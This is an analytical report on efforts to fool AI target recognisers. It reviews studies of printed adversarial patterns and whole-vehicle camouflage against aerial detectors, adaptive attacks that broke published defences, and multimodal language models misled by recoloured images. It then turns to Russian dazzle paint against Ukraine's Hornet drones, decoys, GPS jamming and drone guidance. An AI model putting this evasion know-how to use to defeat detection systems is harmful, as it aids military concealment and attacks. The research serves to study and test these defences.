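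In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested printed patterns on real cars. They put paper sheets on the roofs, or strips on the ground around the cars, and filmed from a tenth-floor balcony 40 metres up and from a drone at 60 metres. They had trained the detector, YOLOv3, on overhead pictures of cars. Its confidence fell by 25 to 80 percent, depending on the car, the light and the type of pattern.

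In the worst results, the detector's confidence fell by 25 percent. A fall of that size would take a confidence of 0.9 down to 0.68, and the detector would still report the car. In the best results, confidence fell by 80 percent, which would take it from 0.9 to 0.18, and the detector would no longer report the car.

Any sheet on a roof covers part of the car, so even a random pattern can lower the detector's confidence. In computer tests, random patterns cut it by 29 percent in the street and 51 percent in the car park. The printed designs did clearly better than that in the street, but in the car park they averaged the same 51 percent. Du and colleagues didn't film printed random patterns, so the car-park result is weak evidence that the design itself worked there. They also had ideal conditions for a hider, because they knew everything about the detector and designed each pattern with pictures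 of the place where they would use it.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, repeated the computer part of this work. Their patterns cut YOLOv3's average precision from 56 percent to between 6 and 11 percent. The outdoor figures in their paper come from Du and colleagues' trial, so they are not a second outdoor test.

Printed patterns failed in the desert trial by Hartnett and colleagues at RAND and Georgetown University. A drone followed a Jeep around a property in California, mostly at 400 feet (about 120 metres), with patterns on the Jeep's roof or on the ground. The researchers ran four versions of their detector on the footage and found no frame in which a pattern worked as intended.

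The patterns had worked on the computer, but sometimes by making the detector report vehicles that weren't there rather than by hiding real ones. In one version, a pattern cut the detector's overall score from 0.71 to 0.14, mostly by causing these false detections. The score for how many real vehicles the detector found fell only from 0.77 to 0.74.

Size was probably the main reason for the failure outdoors. One pattern was developed on satellite pictures with 30-centimetre pixels, where it covered a square 48 metres wide, but the printed sheet was 1.2 metres wide. Even on the computer, changing the size by about 10 percent cancelled the effect. The researchers developed nearly all the patterns without averaging over sizes or angles, and the little averaging they tried didn't help. They conclude that such patterns are not a serious threat to overhead detectors. The trial is good evidence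 that a pattern made for the wrong scale fails, but weaker evidence about patterns made for a particular drone's flying height.

### What printing and height take away

Shrestha and colleagues limited their search to patterns with printable colours, on a panel that would fit on a vehicle, and with detail coarse enough to be visible from the air. To measure which colours were printable, they printed and scanned a colour chart. Their printer's colours were about 46 percent less vivid than designers commonly assume. They then tested the patterns on 2,534 simulated views of three vehicles, from heights of 19 to 63 metres.

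Limiting the pattern to colours a printer can produce did little to weaken it, and against some models the printable version worked better. All the limits together weakened it greatly, cutting its success rate from 4.2 percent to 0.1 percent in one comparison.

Against four detectors, the main patterns made the software miss a vehicle in 3 to 7 percent of cases. An ordinary decal of the same size did so in 1 to 5 percent, and the designed pattern never beat it by more than 2.6 percentage points. Results were better against some segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes, but they depended heavily on height. Against one such model, with the camera almost directly overhead, the success rate was:

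| Height of camera | Vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| 19–30 metres | 69% |
| 30–40 metres | 18% |
| 40–50 metres | 7% |
| 50–63 metres | 4% |

The pattern also stopped working when the camera looked from the side, and it never succeeded beyond 60 degrees from the vertical. The researchers had trained these detectors on pictures from the same simulated city, an advantage that a battlefield recogniser may lack.

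The team also printed a decal, put it on toy-sized vehicles and took photographs equivalent to views from 21 to 49 metres. It failed in all 21 of these. With no successes in n independent trials, the highest success rate that remains plausible at the usual 95 percent level is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 21 trials, that figure is 13.3 percent, which is above the 12.1 percent the simulation predicted. The test was therefore too small to show that printing made the pattern worse.

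Patterns that cover a whole vehicle seem to work much better. They have far more surface than a roof panel and remain visible from the side. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested one in a driving simulator at distances of 5 to 40 metres, then on a 1:18 scale model. They counted a success whenever the detector's confidence fell below 50 percent.

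The next table compares each pattern's effect on the computer with its effect in print.

| Test | On the computer | In print |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, roof sheet, 40 metres | Confidence fell 71% | Fell 66–80% |
| Du and colleagues, strips around car, 40 metres | Confidence fell 81% | Fell 25–57% |
| Du and colleagues, roof sheet, 60 metres | Confidence fell 88% | Fell 25–79% |
| Hartnett and colleagues, sheets on roof or ground, mostly 120 metres | Strong effect on most versions | No effect in any frame |
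| Shrestha and colleagues, decal on toy-sized vehicles | 12% of vehicles lost | None of 21 lost |
| Liu and colleagues, whole-body pattern on scale model | 77–82% success | 66–73% success |

The loss ranges from almost zero to total and tends to be larger when the camera is further away. Only the first two teams used full-sized vehicles outdoors. A drone in its final approach, a few tens of metres from a truck, is within the range where patterns have worked. A reconnaissance drone hundreds of metres up is beyond that range, though a zoom lens may partly compensate for the distance.

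### Detectors the designer could not inspect

An army that hasn't captured a working enemy drone may have to design its pattern against different detection software and hope that it also fools the drone's. Du and colleagues note that in early tests, patterns designed for YOLOv2 worked poorly on Faster R-CNN, another popular detector, and vice versa.

Liu and colleagues also found that patterns designed against a single detector did badly against dissimilar ones. A pattern they designed against several different detectors at once did not lose effectiveness against others. When printed, it succeeded 66 percent of the time against the detectors they had used to design it and 71 to 73 percent of the time against others. Keeping a recogniser secret may therefore give less protection than it once did, at least at short range.

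*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for aerial pictures. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University, the US Army Research Laboratory and Florida State University, used image-generating software to recolour whole vehicles to resemble nearby ground, trees or buildings. Average precision fell from 98 percent to between 11 and 28 percent on the detectors they designed the camouflage to fool, and to between 11 and 39 percent on others.

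These numbers probably overstate what paint could do. The software made a new colouring for each picture, as in the single-picture test where Shrestha and colleagues succeeded every time. A real truck keeps the same paint whatever angle it is seen from. In the only physical test, colours projected onto 3D-printed models lowered the detector's confidence.

### Why many defences failed

An obvious defence is to train a detector to find the camouflage pattern itself. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) trained one on ten known patterns, and it found them almost perfectly. A more general version, tested on 24 patterns in drone pictures, scored 0.68 out of 1 on average. The vehicle detector scored only 0.55 on vehicles without a pattern, so a patterned truck could be easier to find than a bare one. But the general version almost entirely missed two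 black-and-white patterns unlike those it had learned from, which is the same weakness with unfamiliar pictures as the detectors it was meant to protect.

A hider who knows about the pattern detector can include it in the search and look for a pattern that gets past both programs. Researchers call this an adaptive attack, and it has defeated many published defences for image classifiers. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven worked by disrupting the information that guides the search, which is how the network's confidence changes when a pixel changes slightly. This made the network's errors harder to find but did not remove them. They estimated the missing information in other ways, and defeated six of the seven defences completely and the last one partly.

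The inventors had mostly tested their defences against existing attacks, rather than attacks designed to beat those particular defences. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 more defences, even though most of the inventors had tried such adaptive attacks themselves. These attacks were on digital pictures, where an attacker can try thousands of changes in minutes. Someone using paint to hide from a detector has fewer chances, but can do most of the searching on a computer if they have a copy of the detector's software.

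Adversarial training has held up better. Engineers create misleading pictures during training and train the network on them with the correct labels. This makes the network better at recognising altered pictures but worse at recognising ordinary ones. In a well-known test by Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT, which used small pictures in ten categories, accuracy on deliberately altered pictures rose from under 4 to about 46 percent, while accuracy on untouched pictures fell from 95 to 87 percent. At those rates, adversarial training improves overall accuracy only if the enemy alters more than about 16 percent of the pictures.

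Larger networks and more training data have narrowed the gap. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74 percent accuracy on altered pictures in the same test, and about 94 percent on untouched ones. They predicted that further growth would bring slow gains, levelling off near 90 percent, where some altered pictures also confuse people. These results are for faint changes to tiny pictures and may not carry over to bold patterns on vehicles.

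Models much larger than ordinary detectors can be fooled too. Fang and colleagues also showed their recoloured aerial pictures to multimodal language models, which can answer questions about images. The models' accuracy in judging whether a vehicle was present fell from 96 to about 11 percent. Some of that drop may be due to ordinary camouflage, since the recoloured vehicles looked like trees or fields. The researchers asked people which colouring best matched its surroundings, but not whether they could still find the vehicle, so the test doesn't show how much better people would have done.

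### Other sensors and human checks

A pattern that misleads an ordinary camera may not affect a thermal one. Suppose a camera misses 70 percent of patterned trucks and a thermal sensor misses 30 percent. If the errors are independent and a report from either is enough, the pair misses 21 percent. But the false alarms of both sensors also add up. The errors may not be independent, because a truck under a net with a cold engine can be hard for both sensors to find. A second sensor also adds weight and cost, which matter more on a cheap drone than on a large aircraft.

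People are hard to fool with patterns designed for software, and a bright printed sheet may even catch their attention. But they can only correct the software's mistakes in images they see. Adhikari and colleagues point out that when software screens drone footage first, the operator never receives the images in which the software found nothing. The operator can therefore reject a decoy, but has no chance to spot a vehicle the software missed. A pilot who marks the target before terminal guidance takes over avoids this problem, though a pattern might still disrupt the tracking afterwards.

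In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a programme on such defences called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). Much of its lasting output was for testing defences, and it didn't produce a general one. The testing material includes public software for running attacks against a proposed defence and a collection of photographs of printed patterns. GARD also supported the toolbox that Hartnett and colleagues used to design their patterns.

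A newer DARPA programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is setting up a team to attack military AI systems under realistic conditions, using physical patterns among other methods. Such trials could fill a large gap, because the published ones used civilian cars and detectors that researchers had trained themselves. The Pentagon has good reason to keep the results secret, since an enemy could also use a list of patterns that work against its recognisers.

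## Attempts to fool AI targeting in the war in Ukraine

Researchers have mostly tested adversarial patterns on civilian cars and small models. Russia has tried disguises on warships, bombers and army trucks that Ukraine was trying to destroy. These cases could be more informative than laboratory tests, but hardly any measurements of the results are public.

### Black paint and car tyres

In 2023 Russia's Black Sea Fleet painted large parts of some warships black. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* notes that the new paint appeared around the time Ukraine began firing Storm Shadow, a British cruise missile that uses an infrared camera to find its target. The outlet thinks the paint was meant to break up the ships' infrared outline.

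Near the target, such a missile compares its camera's view with a stored picture and usually aborts the attack if the two don't match. It can do this without a recogniser trained on thousands of examples, so Ukraine could respond to new paint by loading a new picture. Ukrainian missiles hit several of the fleet's ships later in 2023, but outsiders don't know how many missiles failed to find a match, so they can't tell whether the paint helped.

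In late August 2023, satellite images showed at least five Tu-95 and three Tu-160 bombers at Russia's Engels-2 air base under a covering later identified as tyres. Days earlier, Ukraine had first used a land-attack version of its Neptune missile, which a Ukrainian official told The War Zone also matches infrared images to find targets. The outlet concluded that the tyres were most likely meant to confuse the missile. Others thought they might give the aircraft some physical protection against drones.

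An unmodified Neptune couldn't have reached Engels at the time, because its range was about 250 miles and the base is roughly 300 miles from the Ukrainian border. The drones that had already attacked the base were crude, and there was no proof that any of them used image matching. If the outlet's explanation is right, Russia put its countermeasure in place before the missile threatened the base. Meanwhile, ground crews had to clear the tyres off the aircraft before every flight, and the rubber would have fed any fire that a small drone started.

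A year later, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, used the tyres as an example in a talk about AI. She said that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Moore was describing how software responds to images of such planes, and she didn't cite a Russian order or a missile that had missed. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) nevertheless treated her remark as official confirmation of Russia's purpose.

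Her remark is still evidence that the trick can work on some software. She was more worried about slow retraining, because if it took six months to teach a model to recognise aircraft with tyres on their wings, the enemy could switch to something else the next day.

Russia also painted outlines of Tu-95 bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2, next to the real aircraft, and painted a submarine with a fake tower at a naval base. The War Zone suggests that Russia meant them to draw missiles onto empty concrete, but gives no example of this happening.

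In June 2025 Ukraine attacked several air bases with small drones that it had smuggled into Russia, and hit some bombers that had tyres on their wings. The attack is weak evidence of whether tyres protect aircraft against AI targeting, because people were flying the drones by video link, with software mainly as a backup.

### How the Hornet finds a truck

The best-documented case began with a Ukrainian campaign against Russian supply trucks far behind the front. Altman (2026), in *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, interviewed a drone officer from the Azov corps, which developed the method. The corps extended the range of cheap drones from about 50 kilometres to 250 and first used them in combat around January or February 2026. Each unit sends drones to its own section of road in what the officer called "hunting mode".

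One of these drones is the Hornet, a small fixed-wing aircraft that costs about $6,000. Its American maker, Perennial Autonomy, belongs to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The company doesn't publish specifications, so *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) relies largely on what Russians learned from wreckage. By that account, the Hornet flies along roads at altitudes of up to 200 metres and usually picks out a target from 300 to 500 metres away. It cruises at about 110 kilometres an hour, so its software has 10 to 16 seconds before the drone reaches the target, or less if the target is driving towards it.

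When the software recognises something, a prompt appears on the operator's screen, and the operator decides what to attack. The drone then dives at the chosen target by itself. The Azov officer said the software could also do all of this without a person, but that the unit's policy was to leave the decision to the operator. A spokesperson for Brave1, Ukraine's defence technology programme, told the US government-funded broadcaster RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike.

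A disguise could therefore help a truck mainly while the drone is searching. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) makes this point and adds that bold paint makes the truck far more conspicuous to any Ukrainian who might be looking.

How much a disguise helps depends on how many drones each operator supervises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software flags 70 percent of plain trucks and 20 percent of painted ones. An operator watching video from one drone notices 90 percent of the trucks the software misses, so together they find 97 percent of the plain trucks and 92 percent of the painted ones. The paint barely helps. If the operator has to watch four drones and notices only 25 percent of the missed trucks, they find 78 percent of the plain trucks and 40 percent of the painted ones. Paint could therefore become more useful as armies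 give each operator more drones.

### Stripes and swirls

The first reports of painted trucks date from the end of May 2026. Khomenko's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones* describes a photograph of a Russian KAMAZ truck in black and white stripes, much like the dazzle-painted ships of 1917. The Ukrainian outlet Defense Express discussed the photograph on 30 May. The next day, the Russian site www1.ru reported in *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026) that the stripes covered almost the entire truck, including the wheels, and were meant to counter the Hornet's optical systems. Russian military bloggers gave the same explanation. None of these sources is an official order, but there is little doubt about the stripes' purpose.

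Russian attempts to fool AI targeting began about four months after Azov first used its modified drones in combat. By then the losses were serious. Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026) cites a count of more than 60 trucks burned on two southern roads in three weeks of May. The four months measure the time to a first attempt, not how long the advantage lasted.

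Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes trucks "out of distribution" for the drone's software. He thought the paint might work better than many people realised, but not for long. Ukraine would need to retrain the software on thousands of images of painted trucks, and Russia could then change the pattern.

Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, also expected unfamiliar patterns to affect the detector. Developers can't just make the software more tolerant of odd-looking vehicles because, as De Cubber explained, a model that has learned to find military buses shouldn't also identify school buses as targets. Civilians use the same roads as the Russian trucks, so Ukraine has a strong reason to keep its software strict, even though this makes it easier to fool with paint.

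A second pattern, with leaf-like swirls, soon appeared on a Ural truck. Newdick had pictures of both patterns by 1 June, two days after the Defense Express report. Ukraine could hardly have collected images, retrained its software and made the stripes useless in that time, so the swirls probably weren't a response to anything Ukraine had done. RFE/RL suggested that the patterns might already be evolving, as Humphreys had predicted, but it is more likely that two workshops were trying out different ideas.

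Neither workshop is likely to have tested its pattern on the Hornet's own software. Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* reports that Russia took a Hornet apart but didn't obtain the software that makes it work. The painters could have used published detectors instead, but the stripes look more like an idea borrowed from naval history than the result of a computer search.

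### Reasons to doubt the paint

Some of the harshest criticism came from Russian bloggers. According to Charter 97, a Belarusian news site, the channel Two Majors joked that the stripes would help only if the truck was driving in a herd of zebras. It said that three AI chatbots, shown the striped truck, had recognised both the truck and the attempt to disguise it. This is a poor test of the paint, because a chatbot runs on powerful computers and can analyse a good photograph, while a drone's small computer has to find a distant truck in moving video within seconds.

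Several experts said that paint does little against thermal cameras. In *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a France 24 article that Modern Ghana republished, the Canadian researcher Branka Marijan said dazzle paint would offer very little protection if the drone mainly used heat to find targets. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute said how well it worked would depend on the quality of the sensors and software, and on whether the Russians also hid the truck's heat.

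This objection is weaker for the Hornet than for many other drones. Shumlianskyi reports that it carries two daytime cameras, and that Russians had seen a forward-looking thermal camera on it only as an experiment in early spring 2026. If most Hornets still lacked one in June, the painters were right to target daytime cameras. Adding a thermal camera to every drone would change that, but it would also raise the price.

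The pattern could help Ukraine. Newdick notes that nothing else on the battlefield looks like a zebra-striped truck, so a drone that had learned the pattern could treat it as proof that the vehicle was Russian. Marijan warns that software trained too aggressively on one pattern might also flag a logo on a civilian van or a design on a building.

In UNITED24 Media's *Russia's "Zebra" Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026), Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, promised to hit "these zebras, ostriches, rhinos" however the Russians painted their vehicles. He gave no figures, and a Ukrainian commander would have good reason to call the paint useless even if it was causing trouble.

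### What happened after June

The paint didn't stop the campaign. Euromaidan Press reports that the mapper Clément Molin, who counted only strikes confirmed on video, found 600 Russian cargo trucks destroyed or damaged in June and 240 in the first week of July. The daily average rose from 20 to 34.

These totals don't separate painted trucks from plain ones. If 5 percent of the trucks had stripes and the drones missed every one of them, losses would fall by at most 5 percent, which nobody would notice while the overall count was rising by 70 percent. The totals also depend on the number of drones. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets over about three months to early September, and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting.

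Russia was trying several other countermeasures at the same time, which makes it harder to tell how much effect the paint had. The Azov officer told Altman in June that Russia was hanging nets far behind the front line and posting people with shotguns every 50 metres along critical roads. At that spacing, a 100-kilometre road needs about 2,000 people on duty. The officer said nothing had worked yet, but that Russia might find an effective tactic within a month or so.

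On 15 June, two weeks after the stripes appeared, the partisan group Atesh reported that Russian forces near Crimea were disguising military vehicles as civilian ones (Litnarovych, 2026, *Russian Forces Disguise Military Vehicles as Civilian Trucks Near Crimea Supply Routes*). Unlike stripes, a convincing civilian disguise can mislead the operator as well as the software. It also puts real civilian drivers in greater danger if Ukrainian forces stop trusting that vehicles that look civilian are civilian.

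In July, UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) summarised remarks Humphreys had made about the stripes to The Economist. It is hard to find any later account that identifies a strike on a painted truck, describes a model retrained on the stripes or says whether Russian units kept using them. Brave1's spokesperson said Ukraine was continuously adapting but declined to give specifics. The practice may have spread, or a few units may have tried it and given up.

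### The figures that would settle it

The most useful evidence would be the drones' video and a log of what the software flagged. Analysts would have to search the full recordings for painted trucks, because a truck that both the software and the operator missed won't appear in any strike report. They could then compare how often the software flagged painted and plain trucks at similar distances and in similar light.

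If the paint works as well as its users hope, Ukraine could probably find out quickly, because a large drop in detection can be seen in a few cases. Suppose the software normally flags 70 percent of trucks. If it flagged only 20 percent of painted ones, about ten independent encounters would usually reveal the difference. Detecting a fall to 50 percent would take about 45 encounters, and a fall to 60 percent about 170.

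Ukrainian drone units hold much of this video, and Perennial Autonomy may have some too, since it develops the Hornet's software itself. DroneXL (2026), summarising a New York Times investigation, gives an autonomous hit rate of more than 70 percent for Schmidt's drones, but that figure can't replace the video because it doesn't show how many trucks the drones flew past without detecting.

Russian supply units could also test the paint by comparing losses per trip for painted and plain trucks. As with the dazzle ships of 1918, they would have to choose at random which trucks to paint, or differences between the trucks' routes could distort the result. Both sides would probably keep their results secret.

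### Decoys in the air

Russia also uses decoy drones to fool radar. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes how Russia has sent unarmed drones alongside its armed Shaheds since 2024. The foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya both carry a Luneburg lens, which focuses radar waves and reflects them back towards the radar, so that a small, light drone produces an echo similar to a Shahed's.

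Édouard Maurin cites media reports that decoys made up 50 percent of the drones in Russian attacks. In a Ukrinform report that he links to, Ukraine's air force spokesman puts the share at about 40 percent. The figures may differ because the share varies from one period to another.

Decoy drones that never fool a camera can still help armed drones get through. Suppose Russia launches 250 armed drones and Ukraine can shoot down 200 drones, so 50 get through. If Russia adds 250 decoys that Ukraine can't distinguish from the armed drones, Ukraine still shoots down 200 drones, but only about 100 of them are armed, so about 150 armed drones get through.

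The cost of shooting down a decoy depends on what the defender fires. Maurin estimates that a decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. A defender who fires a $500,000 missile at a $10,000 decoy spends 50 times as much as the attacker. Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone costs $2,500, so even if Ukraine needs three to stop a $10,000 decoy, it spends less than Russia, though the decoy still takes up the crews' time. Ukraine has also built its own long-range decoy, the Spectr, to exhaust Russian air defences.

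These effects don't require any AI to make a mistake, so evidence that decoys drain air defences doesn't show that they can fool a target recogniser.

### Maurin's plan to deceive the whole chain

Maurin wants armies to extend deception to every automated step between a sensor and a decision to attack. They would give the software false signals to detect and classify, fast enough to disrupt the pace of its decisions. He proposes coordinating these efforts from the smallest units up to a corps, so that decoys, fake radio traffic and real movements all support the same false story.

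The idea grew out of his service in Ukraine. In January 2025, at a command post in Pokrovsk, he made a fake radio call for help, pretending to be in a trench that either side might have held. Two minutes later, a Ukrainian drone's camera showed two soldiers coming out of a bunker with what seemed to be a prisoner and starting to check the trench. Their response showed that the Russians held the position and were listening to Ukrainian radio.

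That case involved deceiving people, and Maurin says the effect on automated classifiers is his "proposal, not an observed result". He has a commercial interest in the proposal because he founded Fog Defence, which develops decoys that imitate the signals of military units. He expects a false signal to work best the first time the enemy encounters it, because software can learn to recognise a known fake.

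He argues that even a decoy the enemy rejects uses up some of its analysts' attention or computing capacity. This seems to overstate the benefit, because software may need only a fraction of a second to reject a familiar decoy, and each fake the enemy identifies gives it another training example. The deceiver may also learn less from software than Maurin learned at Pokrovsk, where the soldiers gave themselves away by coming out to look. A program that recognises a false signal can discard it without doing anything the other side can observe.

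## How fast drones and jamming have countered each other in Ukraine

Ukrainian observers watched many satellite-guided shells and bombs land, so there are far more public measurements of Russia's jamming of these weapons than of its painted trucks, for which there are almost none.

### The Excalibur shell

Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers itself to coordinates the gun crew enters before firing. In flight, the shell estimates its position from motion sensors and corrects the estimate with signals from GPS satellites. If a jammer drowns out those signals, or a spoofer replaces them with false ones, the shell can drift off course.

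In the best-known account of Excalibur's decline, Daniel Patt told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that the shell hit its targets 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used it but only 6 percent after six weeks (Patt 2024, *Too Critical to Fail*). Patt, who later co-wrote the Hudson report on fast adaptation, credited the example to Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute.

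The fall was real, but it probably took longer than six weeks. The same month, Patt told Defense One (2024) that it had taken "a few months". In May 2024 The Washington Post described confidential Ukrainian assessments in which the hit rate fell from more than 50 percent in early 2023 to less than 10 percent over several months. Kyiv Post, citing the New York Times, gives rates of 55 percent in January 2023 and 6 percent in August, based on nearly 3,000 shells. These records begin in December 2022, so they don't show how long the shell had worked well before then.

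The later figures are also less certain, because Ukraine was firing far fewer shells and observers missed many of the impacts. If they saw only 50 shells land in August and three of them hit, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 17 percent, still far below 55 percent.

The reported costs don't quite match the hit rates. At $1.9 million per hit and one hit in 19 shells, each shell would cost $100,000. At that price, the January cost of $300,000 per hit would mean that a third of the shells hit, not 55 percent.

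Jamming may not explain all of Excalibur's decline in accuracy. Ukrainian crews found the shell slow to program, and some may have skipped steps. Guided shells from other countries also became less accurate, including some that didn't use GPS, and the Ukrainian assessments couldn't explain why. Gunners had largely stopped using Excalibur by the time the United States ended deliveries in late 2023.

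### Why the bombs lasted longer

American JDAM kits, which turn ordinary bombs into guided ones, reached Ukraine in February 2023. According to The Washington Post, their hit rate fell within weeks, and some bombs missed by about 1.2 kilometres. Losing the GPS signal alone shouldn't cause such large errors, because the US Air Force expects half of these bombs to land within 30 metres of the target without GPS if the aircraft gives them an accurate starting position. The Russians may have been sending false GPS signals, or Ukraine's Soviet-built jets may have been supplying poor starting positions.

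In May the Americans delivered an improved version of the bombs. Russia jammed harder over the summer, and the hit rate fell to its lowest point in July. But it was above 60 percent for much of the year, and Ukraine kept using the bombs. A senior Ukrainian official said that Washington had not responded to similar feedback about Excalibur.

This comparison supports the view that quick updates can preserve an advantage. But a bomb carries much more explosive than a shell, so it can land further from the target and still destroy it.

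Another American bomb, the small GBU-39, hit its target nearly 90 percent of the time. Ukraine first received it in November 2023 and completed the assessments by April 2024, so that figure covers at most six months. Ukrainian officials expected the weapons that still worked to become less effective within a year.

### Frequencies and jammers

The pilot of a small attack drone steers by live video, so the drone needs one radio link for commands and another for the video. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study by Oleksandra Molloy for the Australian Army, describes how the contest over these links developed. Molloy interviewed 38 people, including Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers and Australian officials and specialists.

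In 2023 the drones' main control frequencies were 868 and 915 megahertz. Over the next two years, pilots spread out across frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, which made jamming much harder. A 50-watt jammer covering only the 47 megahertz between the two old frequencies transmits about one watt per megahertz, but covering the whole new range, it transmits only about a nineteenth of that.

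Jammers became stronger in response. A 20-watt module could be effective in 2022 or 2023, but by 2026 a module with less than about 50 watts per channel was often not worth carrying. Some manufacturers now build jammers that detect the drone's frequency and transmit only on that frequency. Drones, in turn, hop between frequencies. One manufacturer told Molloy that a Russian jammer called Shtora transmits for 15 seconds and then pauses, and that Ukrainian pilots have learned to use the pauses.

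Many of these changes need only new settings, so a unit with its own programmers can make them quickly. Patt testified that units able to reprogram their own drones had an "efficiency" of about 50 percent, while those that depended on companies struggled to reach 20 percent. Units with programmers may also have had better pilots, so faster updates may not explain the whole difference.

### Optical fibre

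Radio jamming does not affect fibre-optic drones, because a cable carries both the commands and the video. A Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that his company built its first such drone in 2022. At the time, 500 metres of fibre cost $1,000, so a 15-kilometre spool would have cost $30,000, far too much for a weapon that flies only once.

On 7 March 2024 Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert, documented Russian attack drones controlled through fibre-optic cable. Ukrainians reproduced the design within a week, but their production of fibre drones grew substantially only in 2024 and 2025. Meanwhile, Russia was using fibre drones in the Kursk region against the supply routes of Ukrainian troops who had crossed the border in August 2024. Russia was the first to use fibre drones on a large scale, although Ukraine may have had the idea earlier.

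How long jamming kept its advantage depends on which date is used for the arrival of fibre-optic drones. A working version existed in 2022 and appeared in combat in 2024, but neither army had large numbers until about 2025. Ukrainian engineers made their copy in a week because they needed only one working drone, while supplying whole brigades required factories and thousands of kilometres of fibre.

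Jamming still has some value because both armies continue to fly radio-controlled drones. The spool of cable on a fibre-optic drone is heavy, so the drone can carry less explosive, and the cable can catch on trees. In January 2026 fibre-optic drones typically reached 15 to 25 kilometres. Later reports put the range at 40 to 50 kilometres, and Russia was reportedly trying to extend it to 65.

Soldiers defend themselves against fibre-optic drones with nets and shotguns. In the woods of Kursk, the drones were easier to shoot because they had to fly slowly to protect their cables. One soldier told Molloy that hitting a drone with a rifle at 300 metres in open country is nearly impossible. Fibre from earlier flights also covers the fields and tangles with the cables of new drones. Ukraine has tested lasers, but they need a lot of electricity and may reach only a few hundred metres.

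### Terminal guidance by late 2026

Terminal guidance offers another way around jamming. According to CSIS figures, which came partly from manufacturers, it made successful strikes several times more common. Molloy cites a reported rise in the success rate from about 30 percent early in the war to about 70 percent by 2024, but the pilots and radios changed over that time as well as the software.

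Software that steers a drone when its link to the pilot fails helps more when jamming cuts the link more often. Suppose a pilot hits 60 percent of targets when the link holds and none when it fails. If jamming cuts half of the links, the hit rate is 30 percent, and software that steers as well as the pilot doubles it to 60 percent. If jamming cuts nine links in ten, the software raises the hit rate tenfold, from 6 to 60 percent. Two manufacturers could therefore accurately report very different gains from the same software.

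Ruzic reports that by mid-2024 Russia also claimed a high hit rate, 77.7 percent, for the Lancet, an attack drone that uses smuggled Nvidia computers for autonomous targeting. Russia has an interest in reporting a high number, and the figure doesn't show how often the Lancet would have hit without autonomous targeting.

If terminal guidance does raise the hit rate from 30 to 70 percent, it is worth paying for. A $500 drone that hits 30 percent of the time costs about $1,670 per hit. At 70 percent, an army could spend about $670 more on each drone without raising the cost per hit. The limit is lower if the computer's weight reduces the drone's range or explosive payload, or if the software often locks onto the wrong object.

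Reliable figures for the share of drones that had such software by late 2026 are hard to find. Ukraine reportedly used about 3,300 Hornets a month over the summer, which would be less than 2 percent of the more than 200,000 drones of all kinds it used each month in 2025. Other models also carry guidance software, so the full share is higher. But Molloy, whose study runs to mid-2026, writes that the two armies had begun fielding only a small number of drones that could identify a target and home in on it, and calls the technology "immature and unreliable at scale".

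Some of these drones can also choose their own targets. *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), an interview on the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, reports that a Russian Molniya drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three people. It says analysis of the wreckage showed that the drone had selected the target itself. Wreckage can reveal a camera, a computer and software capable of this, but investigators would need a log, recorded video or proof that the drone had no link to a pilot to establish that the software made the choice on that flight. The interviewee works for The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that sells AI guidance, so he has an interest in such systems appearing capable.

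Ukraine has similar technology. In March, soldiers of its Khartiia brigade said the Bumblebee, a drone from another of Eric Schmidt's companies, can pick out a target and attack it with or without a pilot. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reported in late October that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had warned AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as the following year.

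### Interceptors

When jamming fails to stop a drone, another drone can ram it. Ukrainian crews first destroyed a fixed-wing drone with a small attack drone in February 2024. Ukraine made 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025, and by early 2026, about two years after that first success, its forces were receiving about 1,500 a day.

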